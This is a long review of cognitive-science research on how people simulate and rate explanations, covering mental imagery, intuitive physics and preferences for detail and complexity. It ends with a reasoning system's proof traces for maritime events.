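The usual test involves colliding balls. Ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. The model removes A from the scene and lets B continue on its original path. Because people are unsure exactly how balls move, the model adds a little randomness to the motion and runs the simulation many times. If B misses the gate in, say, 90 of 100 runs, the model predicts that most people will agree that A caused B to go through, whereas if B misses in only 20, it predicts that most will disagree. Eye-tracking supports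 the idea that people do something similar. When they judge such collisions, they look at where the balls actually go and along the path a ball would have taken without the collision.

To work out what would have happened without a cause, people have to imagine removing it while keeping everything before it the same. Suppose that a small fire starts in a barn and the sprinklers stop it from spreading. To judge whether the barn would otherwise have burned down, a person must imagine the sprinklers failing after the fire has started. By contrast, someone who only learned that the sprinklers had stayed off might reasonably conclude that there had been no fire. People generally imagine the removal correctly, and removing a cause in this way is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

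So for this kind of simulation, a person needs a factor to change and enough knowledge of the scene to work out what would happen next. "The heater and the kettle overloaded the circuit" names factors to change but describes little of the scene, which a householder already knows. An equally brief explanation of an unfamiliar machine would leave someone with nothing to simulate. This is an inference from how the models work. The experiments with colliding balls don't test it, because they show people the whole scene and don't give them an explanation.

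The simple version of the test also fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. With a second 1,500-watt heater in the kitchen, three appliances together draw 37.5 amperes. If any one of them were off, the other two would still draw 25 amperes and blow the fuse, so by the simple test none of the three was a cause. According to the encyclopedia, no agreed account handles all such cases. The encyclopedia also raises the question of how anyone could simulate an economy, which applies directly to the answer about unemployment in Michigan.

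### How little people imagine

These models start with an exact size, position, mass and friction for every object in the scene, but people imagine far less detail. In *Non-commitment in mental imagery* (Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman, 2023), more than 1,800 people across five studies imagined scenes such as a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. They then said whether their image had included each of nine properties.

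Most people said they had not imagined two to four of the nine properties. Nearly everyone had imagined where a person stood relative to an animal, or how big a piece of fruit was, but about 80 percent had not imagined what the person was wearing, and few had imagined the person's age or build. Ullman (2023), in *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, adds that people left out basic properties even when they described their image as highly vivid.

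The last study removed the option of saying that a property was absent and asked people to describe it. This time 99 percent described the clothes, some including details such as the rips in the jeans. Ullman thinks people most likely build a sparse image and fill in details on request, without noticing. He concedes that they might instead have built a rich image and failed to take in parts of it, though he doubts one version of that idea. A follow-up paper, *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, has since supported his explanation.

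Ullman compares the imagination to a video game. A programmer creating a scene of somebody knocking a ball off a table begins with objects that have a size, a position and a direction of travel. Drawing them on the screen is a separate step, and many questions about the scene don't require it. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes people reasoning about physics with simplified versions of objects, which keep mass, position and approximate shape but leave out fine visual detail.

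If that is right, knowing that the heater was plugged into the same circuit helps someone simulate the kitchen, but knowing that the kettle was blue does not. Both details are concrete, so the difference between them is not their level of abstraction.

### Simulating part of a scene

People also leave whole objects out. The evidence for this came out of a challenge to the idea that people simulate physical events at all. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021) reported three kinds of error that a faithful simulation shouldn't produce. People lost track of which object was which, and they often reversed the order of important events when predicting what would happen. They also committed the conjunction fallacy, rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which is logically impossible.

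Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) studied the third error in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*. Their participants watched 600-millisecond animations in which a cannonball flew towards a pink sphere falling above a field of grass with a hole in it. Each clip stopped before the cannonball hit or missed, and participants judged how likely various outcomes were. In the scenes that produced the fallacy, they thought it more likely that the cannonball would hit the sphere *and* the sphere would land on the grass than that the sphere would land on the grass.

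The explanation that Bass and colleagues propose is that the second question doesn't mention the cannonball, so people sometimes fail to simulate it. They write this as an equation. Let *H* be the cannonball hitting the sphere, *G* the sphere landing on the grass, and *s* the probability that a person simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. Then the person's estimate of *G* is:

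*s* × [P(*H*) × P(*G* if hit) + (1 − P(*H*)) × P(*G* if missed)] + (1 − *s*) × P(*G* if missed)

The part in square brackets is the correct answer. People who forget the cannonball get the last term, because they imagine the sphere dropping as though nothing could hit it.

The fallacy can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose the sphere is falling straight towards the hole, and the cannonball has a 90 percent chance of hitting it. The sphere has an 80 percent chance of landing on the grass if it is hit and a 10 percent chance if it is not. The chance that it is hit and then lands on the grass is 72 percent. The correct chance that it lands on the grass by any route must be higher, and is 73 percent. But someone who leaves out the cannonball will say 10 percent. If that happens 13 percent of the time, the average estimate falls to about 65 percent, below the 72 percent for the two events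 together.

Sixty people judged fifteen scenes, with five starting positions for the sphere and three paths for the cannonball. Across all fifteen, they correctly rated the conjunction lower, by about 6 points out of 100, but in the four scenes most like the original ones they rated it 9 points higher. The best-fitting value of *s* was 0.87, and with that one number the model's predictions correlated with people's errors at 0.91 across the scenes. It's unclear from the data whether 13 percent of people left out the cannonball every time or everybody left it out occasionally. People also committed the fallacy in some scenes where the model predicts little or none, so partial simulation probably isn't the whole cause. It also doesn't obviously explain the other two errors, the lost identities and the reversed order.

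The cannonball was in plain view in every clip, but people simulated it reliably only when the question named it. An explanation that names a factor may likewise prompt people to simulate that factor. Answer 1 in the kitchen example, "something electrical failed", doesn't name the heater, so a listener could imagine the morning without thinking of the heater.

### One moving thing at a time

Naming more factors makes an explanation harder to simulate, because people seem to move only one imagined object at a time. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) ran nine experiments with 313 participants. They showed people bouncing balls that vanished and asked them to imagine the rest of the motion up to a set point, such as when a ball would hit the ground. People's estimates matched the true time well with one ball, but with two, their answers fitted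 a model that moves one ball and then the other much better than a model that moves both together.

Very strong cues that the two balls belonged together reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) reports that people did far better when the balls stayed visible. It also quotes Ullman on an attempt to pay participants for accuracy, which made no apparent difference. Ullman had expected a limit of three or four.

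If the limit applies outside the laboratory, it favours explanations that present events one after another. A person can imagine "the heater went on, and then the kettle went on" in sequence, but not five causes interacting at once, however plainly each is described. This could be one reason people reject very elaborate explanations. However, participants in these experiments didn't read explanations, and imagining exactly when a ball will land is more demanding than imagining that a heater is on.

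People don't have to simulate everything they reason about, either. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people's reaction time*, had people predict the path of a ball and timed their answers. A person can imagine the ball's motion, or reason that the ball can't pass through the table because both are solid. The response times showed signs of both, and a model that combines the two explained patterns that other models couldn't. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* reports that a 2025 paper by the same three researchers supports the view that people mix simulation and abstraction to suit the situation and the task.

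It is less clear when people switch from simulation to a rule. In *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025), a model that simulates short stretches and falls back on a rule of thumb when simulation becomes too demanding matched people's predictions about objects in cups of different shapes. But *Thinking inside the box* found signs of simulation where a rule would have been enough. People predicted which of two goals a ball would reach first, and in some scenes a barrier completely blocked one goal. Even then, they answered faster when given information about the ball's motion, which would speed up a simulation but doesn't help with noticing the barrier.

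A person who mixes the two methods can use an explanation that gives a general rule for one step and a concrete sequence for the next. Aronowitz and Lombrozo point out that many real explanations mix the two this way.

### Details that make no difference

The most awkward result for the thesis comes from Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), who asked in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* how people decide which objects to include in a simulation. People can't simply include the objects that affect the outcome, because they would have to simulate the full scene to identify them, and simplifying it would then be pointless.

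They propose instead that people build the scene as they simulate it. In a task where a ball falls through a set of obstacles, the simulation starts with only the ball and the floor. After each step of the ball's motion, the person looks for anything the ball is about to hit and adds it to the simulation. Objects that haven't mattered for a while gradually drop out of memory.

To test this, Chen and colleagues had 220 people predict where the ball would land. On a third of the trials, they then showed each person an obstacle in its true position and in a slightly displaced one, and asked which was correct. How often people remembered an obstacle correlated at 0.87 with the model's predictions. In a rival model by Ho and colleagues, people keep the objects that are most useful for getting the answer right. Its predictions correlated nearly as well, at 0.82, because an object that the ball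 hits usually affects where it lands.

A further experiment separated the two models. Some obstacles deflected the ball but didn't change which of five buckets it fell into. Others strongly affected the outcome, but the ball reached them in only about half of the simulated runs. The rival model predicts that people will remember the second kind and ignore the first. People did the opposite, so its predictions correlated with their memory at −0.65, compared with 0.84 for the step-by-step model.

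An obstacle of the first kind makes no difference to which bucket the ball ends up in, so a moderately abstract explanation would leave it out. But people who simulated the event in their minds had to deal with the obstacle, and they remembered it. The bar in the New Jersey story may be similar. If the friend would have phoned with her news the next day anyway, meeting her in the bar made no difference to the move, but anyone imagining how the move came about has to picture a scene like it.

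Memory for an obstacle is only indirect evidence of the simulation. The scene was also visible while people made their predictions, so they could look at each obstacle when they needed it. Someone listening to an explanation can't do that and has to rely on the speaker or on what they already know. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may search an imagined scene in the same way, but they haven't tested this.

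### Explanations passed from person to person

One study, *Experiential Explanations in Iterated Learning* by Aronowitz, Lewry and Lombrozo, directly compared abstractive and experiential explanations that were matched for quality. Participants passed scientific explanations along a chain, as in the game of telephone. The first experiment had 195 participants and the second had 843.

People remembered both kinds about equally well. This counts mildly against experiential explanations, since Aronowitz and Lombrozo had earlier cited better memory for concrete material as one advantage of such explanations. A third experiment tested explanations of human behaviour, where stories might do better, but the published abstract doesn't report its result.

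Experiential explanations became more abstract as people passed them on, while abstractive ones stayed as abstract as before. This shows that people drop concrete detail when they retell a scientific explanation, but not that they prefer a middle level of abstraction. If retelling moved explanations towards the middle, one would expect very abstract ones to gain some detail, unless the ones in the study were already near the middle. The first listener may still have needed the lost details to understand the explanation, and then had no reason to keep them.

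### What to put in and what to leave out

No experiment described so far gave people explanations at several levels of detail and measured how well they simulated the event afterward. Any advice about how to word an explanation is therefore an inference from experiments in which people reasoned about balls, mazes and imaginary rooms.

The best-supported advice is to name the things that act, because people sometimes leave an unmentioned object out of their simulation, even when it is in front of them. It probably also helps to give the order of events, since people tend to move imagined objects one at a time and often get the order wrong when they have to work it out themselves. The explanation also has to include the critical property, such as the fact that the two appliances shared a circuit, if the listener doesn't already know it. It can usually omit colours, clothes and other details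 of appearance, because people rarely imagine them unless asked. It is not yet known whether such details interfere with a simulation or people just leave them out of it.

For the kitchen, that gives something like this: "Someone turned on the heater, and a few minutes later the kettle. Together they drew more current than the fuse could carry, so it blew and the lights went out." This is about as short as answer 2 and has no figures, but it is less abstract by the entailment test because it includes the order in which the appliances came on. The fuse would have blown in either order. An explanation that suits simulation may therefore need slightly more detail than a moderately abstract one strictly allows, though much less than a detailed story.

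It also won't answer every question the householder might have. Suppose the heater has a 750-watt setting, and the householder wonders whether that would be safe with the kettle on. Imagining the scene doesn't help, because it is as easy to picture the lights staying on as going out. The householder needs the figures from answer 3 and some arithmetic to find that the two would draw 18.75 amperes, still too much for a 15-ampere fuse.

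## Rating experiments with everyday explanations

The householder with the 750-watt heater needs exact figures, but people also seem to like exact figures they have no use for. In *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017) tested whether ordinary people share Strevens's view that an explanation gets better when it drops whatever made no difference to the outcome, and found that they mostly don't.

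### A landslide and a road accident

In the first experiment, 61 people read a made-up newspaper report about a landslide and rated three explanations of it on sliders running from "poor" to "excellent". All three gave the same causes: the sandy soil was unstable, the vegetation didn't hold back the rainwater, and gravity overcame friction on the slope. They differed in how they described those causes:

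- The *abstract* explanation mentioned fine particles, sparse vegetation and a steep slope.
- The *concrete* explanation mentioned particles 2/64 of an inch across, vegetation covering 13 percent of the hill and a slope of 37 degrees.
- The *irrelevant* explanation kept those figures and added that the particles were light brown, that nobody could eat the vegetation, and that the hill was five miles north of the site of a lilac festival.

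People rated the abstract explanation lowest and the other two about equally. If they wanted only the difference-makers, they should have rated the abstract explanation highest and the one with the lilac festival lowest. The result was the same when another 61 people rated explanations of a poor strawberry harvest, where the concrete version gave a temperature of 2 degrees Celsius and winds of 77 miles per hour.

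When asked about each item separately, the participants said that the colour of the particles and the festival had almost nothing to do with the landslide. They also thought the general descriptions, such as "steep slope", were slightly better candidates for a cause than the exact figures. So they preferred the explanation with figures even though they didn't think the figures were more causally relevant. A liking for numbers doesn't explain the preference either, because when a follow-up added ranges to the abstract explanations, such as "low temperature (0–5 degrees Celsius)", the ratings of those explanations didn't improve.

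The design probably helped the concrete version, because participants had just read the exact figures in the report and saw them again on the screen where they gave their ratings. To someone who already knows that the slope was 37 degrees, "a steep slope" can look like a careless summary. A person asking about an unfamiliar landslide has no report to compare the answer with.

The landslide explanations also differed in several details at once. Bechlivanidis and colleagues therefore wrote short explanations of twelve everyday events and changed a single detail in each. In one, Michael had a road accident after drinking eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic at Joe's bar. The concrete explanation gave the drinks, the abstract one said that he had drunk "an excessive amount of alcohol", and the irrelevant one gave the drinks and the name of the bar. Two more experiments used twelve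 new events. The average ratings were:

| Explanations compared | Participants | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact drinks or "an excessive amount of alcohol" | 60 | 77.07 and 67.26 |
| Exact drinks, without or with the name of the bar | 61 | 76.23 and 69.65 |
| Exact description, without or with an irrelevant detail (new events) | 44 | 74.66 and 73.71 |
| "Ethyl chloride" or "highly flammable" material (new events) | 36 | 68.18 and 82.50 |

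The first row repeats the landslide result under tighter control, and the preference for exact quantities appeared in ten of the twelve stories.

The next two rows differ on irrelevant detail. People rated explanations lower for including it in the set with Michael's accident, but not in the later set or in the landslide and strawberry experiments. Bechlivanidis and colleagues first suspected that the difference came from the number of details or the number of explanations on the screen. The later set ruled out both, because it again used one extra detail and two explanations, and the penalty still disappeared.

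In one of the later stories, a man had breathing problems because of a high level of carbon dioxide at the school where he worked. The school is the particular detail, since the carbon dioxide would have harmed him anywhere. But Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that knowing about the school might help a reader picture how it happened. The school also explains why children were in danger and why somebody sued the builder, whereas Joe's bar doesn't seem to explain anything similar. The suggestion about picturing is the closest these experiments come to mental simulation, and it is a conjecture because nobody measured what the participants pictured.

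### When the exact term hides the cause

The last row of the table reverses the order. People preferred the abstract explanation in eleven of the twelve stories, by an average of 14 points. For a warehouse fire, the concrete explanation gave the cause as ethyl chloride and the abstract one as a highly flammable material. In another pair, the concrete version gave the carbon dioxide level as 3,000 parts per million and the abstract version as "very high".

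A reader who doesn't know any chemistry can't tell from "ethyl chloride" why the warehouse burned. But anyone can see that eight vodkas and three gins are too many for Michael, so the exact version conveys everything in the abstract one and adds the quantities. So people care about the difference-maker and also want detail. None of these experiments included an explanation that gives both, such as "ethyl chloride, which is highly flammable", so that would be an obvious further test.

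Bechlivanidis and colleagues offer several guesses about why people want the extra detail. It may make the speaker seem more expert or more truthful, or help with other questions about the same event. Participants may have read the stories more like an insurance agent, who wants to know as much as possible about one accident, than like a policy maker trying to prevent accidents, who wants whatever applies to future ones.

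Bechlivanidis and colleagues also point out that most philosophers who recommend abstraction are discussing explanations of regularities, such as landslides in general, and people might prefer abstraction in those explanations. That doesn't help Blanchard, whose argument for leaving out the exact speed of Suzy's rock is about particular events.

### Adding more causes

These experiments varied how much detail an explanation gives about its causes. Others varied how many causes it cites, and psychologists have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) contrast two such findings in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*. In Lombrozo's 2007 work, people diagnosing alien diseases preferred one disease to two, but in a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues, people judging answers to real questions preferred more causes.

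Zemla and colleagues took 24 answers to eight questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. The questions concerned history, public health, law and social policy. Each of 235 people read one answer, rated whether it was a good explanation, and then rated it on twenty other qualities. The researchers also drew a diagram of the causes in each answer and counted the root causes, those that the answer doesn't explain.

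Answers with more root causes got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), and so did longer answers (0.60). The number of steps between a root cause and the outcome had almost no correlation with ratings (0.08). So readers seemed to prefer answers that cited several separate causes, but not answers that traced each cause through more steps. However, there were only 24 answers, so other differences between them could easily produce such correlations. For example, people who know more causes may also write better. Length no longer predicted ratings after controlling for how well written the answers seemed.

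To deal with this in a second experiment, Zemla and colleagues wrote two answers with entirely different causes for each of six questions, then joined them to make a longer third answer. One question was why China's population was still growing after decades of the one-child policy. One short answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and people in the countryside, and the other was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. Ninety people each read one of the three answers to every question. The joined answer scored higher than the two short ones combined on all six questions, and 75 of the 90 participants gave joined answers higher ratings on average.

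The advantage over the better of the two short answers was smaller, and statistically clear for only three questions. But a joined answer never did worse than either of its parts, even when it contained more causes than people had said beforehand a good answer should have. Joining two answers also makes the text longer, so the experiment can't separate a preference for more causes from a preference for more words. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people judged explanations of psychological findings and found the longer ones more satisfying, which is some evidence of a preference for more words.

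The participants also seem to have taken the causes on trust. One explanation attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, when the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Zemla and colleagues suspect that people judging a finished explanation assume its causes are real and consider whether together they make the outcome seem inevitable. Adding a cause nearly always makes the outcome seem more inevitable.

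### Matching the explanation to the event

To reconcile the two lines of research, Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that people want simple explanations for simple events and complex explanations for complex ones. One of their stories was about a university having a great year. In the simple version, the only evidence is that the university has entered a national top twenty. The complex version adds that nearly all its graduates have found jobs or places at graduate school and that the new students have excellent school grades.

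Three of their four studies did not ask anyone to rate an explanation. In the first, 286 people predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be on a scale from 1 to 9. Their predictions averaged 5.59 for complex stories and 4.95 for simple ones. In the second, 201 people wrote explanations. They used about 31 words for complex stories and 26 for simple ones, but cited almost the same number of causes (1.29 and 1.26). In the fourth, 253 people read stories of equal length in which the news was either all of one kind or a mix of good and bad. They expected the mixed stories to need slightly more complex explanations.

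In their third study, Lim and Oppenheimer asked 523 new people how satisfied they were with explanations that people had written in the second study. Two raters had scored these explanations for complexity from 1 to 10. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and by 0.24 points for simple events.

If people preferred simple explanations for simple events, the second number should have been negative. Instead, people preferred more complex explanations for both simple and complex events, and the preference was stronger for complex events. Lim and Oppenheimer call the result "modest support" for their idea and acknowledge a general preference for complexity.

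Participants wanted more elaboration rather than more causes, since nearly all the explanations cited one or two causes whatever their score. Among the explanations people had written, the complexity score also correlated at 0.87 with word count. Most of these texts were only a sentence or two long, so the study can't show how people would rate a page-long explanation.

### Choosing between rival causes

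Most of the experiments that favour simplicity give participants a different task, in which they have to work out which of several possible causes is the real one.

In Pacer and Lombrozo's alien-disease experiments, one group learned that Hummel's disease can cause both Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease, which together produce two symptoms. An alien could also catch Tritchet's and Morad's separately. Participants chose the most satisfying explanation of one alien's symptoms. The explanation that included Hummel's cited three diseases and left only Hummel's unexplained. If Hummel's was ruled out, the explanation cited just the other two diseases, both unexplained. Eighty-three percent chose the explanation with Hummel's. A second group learned that Hummel's caused only Tritchet's, which produced both symptoms by itself. Either explanation then left one disease unexplained, and only 44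 percent chose the longer one, which included Hummel's.

These percentages come from just 36 people, because almost half of those recruited failed checks on whether they had read the instructions. But a second experiment, with 291 people, gave similar results. Participants first saw 120 aliens and which diseases each had, so they could judge how often the diseases occurred together. They paid attention to these frequencies, but in the version with three diseases they behaved as though the explanation with one unexplained cause had started with a 69 percent chance of being right. They showed this bias when the frequencies favored neither explanation or favored the other one. In a later experiment, committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorted people's memory of the aliens they had seen.

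Zemla and colleagues also counted unexplained causes and found that people preferred explanations with *more* of them. One reason for the difference from the alien disease experiments is that the alien diseases always produce their symptoms, so one cause accounts for what happened as fully as several would. Someone reading about China can't be sure that one cause is enough.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, put this in terms of probability. Suppose a plane crashes, and either its landing system failed or both its wings and its engine did. The odds of the first explanation against the second are:

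[P(landing system) ÷ P(wings and engine)] × [P(evidence if landing system) ÷ P(evidence if wings and engine)]

The first bracket compares the explanations' *prior probabilities*, which are how likely they were before anyone looked at the evidence. The second compares how well they fit the evidence. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the failures are independent, the chance that the wings and engine both fail is 1 in a million, and the first bracket equals 1,000. If a crash was certain under both explanations, the second bracket equals 1, and the simple explanation is 1,000 times more probable.

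Now suppose witnesses saw black smoke from the engine before the crash. A crash with smoke might have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance if the landing system alone had failed, but it would have been certain if the wings and engine had failed. The odds are then 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, so the complex explanation is ten times more probable.

People rarely know such numbers. Johnson and colleagues argue that people instead use simplicity as a sign of high prior probability and complexity as a sign of good fit, and their first study found evidence of both. In four further studies, the preference for simplicity was stronger when causes always produced their effects than when they only sometimes did, and stronger for physical systems than for social ones. That fits the other results fairly well, since the alien diseases always caused their symptoms and the questions from Reddit were mostly about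 society. But complexity can be a misleading sign of good fit. In earlier work on drawing curves through scattered data points, people believed that more complicated curves came closer to the points even when they didn't.

Johnson and colleagues agree that an explanation can be too simple or too complex, but they deny that people aim for a fixed intermediate number of causes. Such a target would be useless, because some events have one cause and others have ten. On their account, people may end up somewhere in the middle because they follow two rough rules, one favoring simpler explanations and the other favoring more complex ones. This claim is weaker than the thesis that people *look for* a middle level.

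### Simplicity by oversight, or for efficiency

Some of the preference for simple explanations may come from a mistake. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo describe an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems. Worn gears would make it run slow, and a winding fault would make it skip hours. Suppose each fault is present in 80 percent of such clocks.

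The chance that a clock has misplaced spring-plugs but neither of the other two faults is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 percent. The chance that it has the other two faults but no misplaced spring-plugs is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 percent, four times as high. But someone who ignores the absent faults will compare 80 percent with 64 percent and choose the spring-plugs. In three studies with 982 people, participants tended to ignore absent causes even though the explanations mentioned them. They did so less when an absence had effects of its own.

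Another proposal is that people like simple explanations for the same reason they like simple methods. Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison ran seven experiments on this with 2,820 people, according to Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. Participants learned of a simple and a complex way an outcome could come about. Some judged which was the better explanation of the outcome, and others judged which was the better way to produce it. In an example from Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS*, a creature turns purple after eating something called "calion". Someone who prefers calion as the explanation should also prefer to feed the creature calion to turn it purple.

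Without information about how common or reliable the causes were, people preferred the simple option in both kinds of judgement. The news summary describes this preference as consistent, but according to the study's abstract, it often shrank and reversed when participants had that information. So people prefer to get a result with as few causes as the situation allows, until they learn that the simple cause is unreliable.

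### Fiends and foes

These averages may hide large differences between people. In *Explanation Fiends and Foes*, Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues (2013) studied how people respond to explanations of unfamiliar products and found two groups. "Explanation fiends" are dissatisfied with a shallow explanation and want to know the mechanism. "Explanation foes" feel they understand less after a detailed explanation than after a rough one, and they also like the product less.

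One product was a tinted food wrapper, and University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers differ in desire for explanation, says new CU-Brown University study* (2012) gives both descriptions of it. In the simple one, the wrapper's white colouring protects food from light that would spoil it. In the detailed one, light waves make atoms in the tint oscillate, so that they absorb the light's energy and reflect it before it can break the bonds between amino acids in the food. Foes rated their own understanding and the wrapper highly after reading the simple description, and fiends did so after reading the detailed one. According to the university, foes are more common.

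Participants also took a short test of reflective thinking, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. People who gave those answers tended to be foes, and people who stopped to think tended to be fiends.

This looks like the best evidence that people reject elaborate explanations, but "detail" here means something different from the slope of 37 degrees. The long description of the wrapper adds a mechanism at a smaller scale, involving atoms and amino acids. Foes might have found it hard to follow, in which case the wrapper example resembles the ethyl chloride one. Fernbach and colleagues suggest another reason, based on what happened when they asked people to explain a product themselves. Foes then felt that they understood the product less and were willing to pay less for it, while fiends were willing to pay more.

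### The illusion of explanatory depth

People generally think that they can explain how things work in more depth than they really can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
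2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something than they had before, and the size of that drop measures the illusion. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capital cities.

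The drop is a difference between two self-ratings, so it isn't a direct measure of how much people know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing, such as a zip, lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of something unrelated, such as how snow forms. Thinking about zips doesn't reveal gaps in what people know about snow, so some of the drop may be a general loss of confidence or a stricter idea of what counts as understanding. People may also misread the first rating question as asking how well they can use a zip. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

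Fernbach and colleagues connect the illusion to their foes, because people who do badly on the test of reflective thinking are more prone to it. They hypothesize that a detailed explanation breaks the illusion, so that reading the description of the wrapper makes foes aware of what they don't know. Their results show that foes feel less knowledgeable both after giving an explanation and after reading a detailed one, but the two effects could have different causes.

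### Satisfaction without comprehension

People can also rate an explanation as more satisfying when it is no easier to understand, or even harder. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some read circular explanations, such as that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can produce visible light. Adding technical terms such as "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.7 points, though people found them no more comprehensible. When the technical terms replaced the plain words, satisfaction still rose by 0.4 points, while comprehensibility fell by about 0.5.

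Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have learned anything from the terms.

Adding jargon to explanations that already gave every step between cause and effect made no clear difference to satisfaction, and replacing their plain words with jargon lowered it by about 0.4 points. This agrees with the result for ethyl chloride, where the technical term replaced words that gave the cause. An unfamiliar term seems to put people off when it replaces information they could have used, but to impress them when the explanation had no such information to replace.

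Asking people to write their own explanation helped correct the ratings. Afterwards, satisfaction with the jargon-filled circular explanations fell by about 0.4 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. So people may rate an explanation differently after trying to use it than they did on first reading. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns of a similar problem with search engines and AI, where people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

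High ratings therefore don't establish that readers have understood an explanation or that it is true, as the Chinese death rate shows. Low ratings are ambiguous too. The foes who disliked the detailed account of the wrapper might still have become better at predicting what a clear wrapper would do to their food, but their ratings didn't measure that.

### Why people might turn down a long explanation

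Blom and colleagues found that people responded poorly to their most complex explanation. The experiments above suggest five possible reasons, with very uneven support.

The best-supported conclusion is that detail can obscure the cause. In both the warehouse fire and the jargon experiments, ratings fell when rewording an explanation removed the plain description of what mattered. This is a reason to avoid unexplained technical terms, but it doesn't count against long explanations that are clear.

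The evidence that *redundancy* lowers ratings is mixed. Irrelevant details lowered ratings in one of four experiments, by less than 7 points. Superfluous causes didn't lower them in the study with joined answers. People do prefer fewer causes when choosing between rival diagnoses, but there the extra cause may be false, which is a better reason to reject it than redundancy.

There is evidence for both halves of the *exposure of ignorance* argument. Trying to explain something makes people feel that they know less, and some people feel that they understand less after reading a detailed explanation. But no experiment has shown that detailed explanations have this effect because readers notice gaps in their knowledge. One could test this by measuring readers' awareness of these gaps before and after they read the detailed text, while making sure that they understand the words.

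An explanation can also tell people what they already know. An electrician who asks why the kitchen went dark doesn't need to hear that too much current blows a fuse. It seems very plausible that such *obviousness* makes readers impatient, but none of these experiments varied what readers knew beforehand and measured the effect on ratings.

That leaves *effort*. The work on efficiency concerned the number of causes needed to produce an outcome, not the time it takes to read about them. The ratings don't show whether effort matters either, because Bechlivanidis and colleagues paid their participants to read every explanation.

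## A rating study of explanations simplified by an AI system

The claim that people reject very elaborate explanations comes mainly from a 2024 study by Blom and colleagues, who simplified a reasoning system's explanations in stages and had people rate the versions. People mostly preferred the fuller versions, and the evidence that they disliked the fullest one is weaker than Blom and colleagues' conclusion implies.

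### Proof traces

Australia's defence research organisation built the reasoning system Consensus to piece together military and maritime events from many reports, including ship and aircraft tracks and messages in English. Lambert, Saulwick and Trentelman (2015), in *Consensus*, describe how its long-term memory stores axioms and definitions separately from facts about the world. When someone asks who was fishing illegally, for example, the system searches for an answer that follows logically from what it has stored.

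A *proof trace* lists every step of that argument. An engineer can use it to find a fault, but it includes steps that no person would bother to state. In one example from the 2015 paper, a woman called Paula Lands says in an intercepted email that she is on a yacht at certain coordinates. To process this sentence, Consensus encodes her as female and animate. Both facts later appeared in one of the explanations that Blom and colleagues tested, as part of the reason for concluding that she was in the Celtic Sea.

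Blom and colleagues turn each trace into an *explanation graph*, a diagram with arrows from premises to what follows from them. It contains the facts someone gave the system, background facts it already had, the inference rules it applied and the conclusions it reached along the way. They count the items in the graph as causes, but the items cause the system's prediction and not always the event itself. High winds help to cause a blizzard, whereas a false radio identity number is only a reason to suspect a ship of illegal fishing. Correcting the number would change the prediction without stopping the fishing. So the explanation is often of a prediction rather than an event such as a pigeon's peck or a blown fuse, and people may want to know different things about it.

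### Three rules applied to one trace

One trace concerns a ship called the *Sea Witch*. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. The Maritime Authority indicated that the *Sea Witch* was emitting a false identity number.
2. So the *Sea Witch* was emitting a false identity number.
3. An aerial patrol saw the ship in the Norfolk Island Offshore Fishery.
4. So the ship was in the fishery.
5. The fishery is an exclusive economic zone (waters where one country controls the fishing).
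6. So the fishery is an exclusive economic zone.
7. So the ship was in the fishery, and the fishery is an exclusive economic zone.
8. So the ship was emitting a false number, it was in the fishery, and the fishery is an exclusive economic zone.
9. It follows that the ship was probably fishing illegally.

A footnote to line 9 gives the rule behind it: according to historical data, a ship that emits a false number in an exclusive economic zone is probably fishing illegally.

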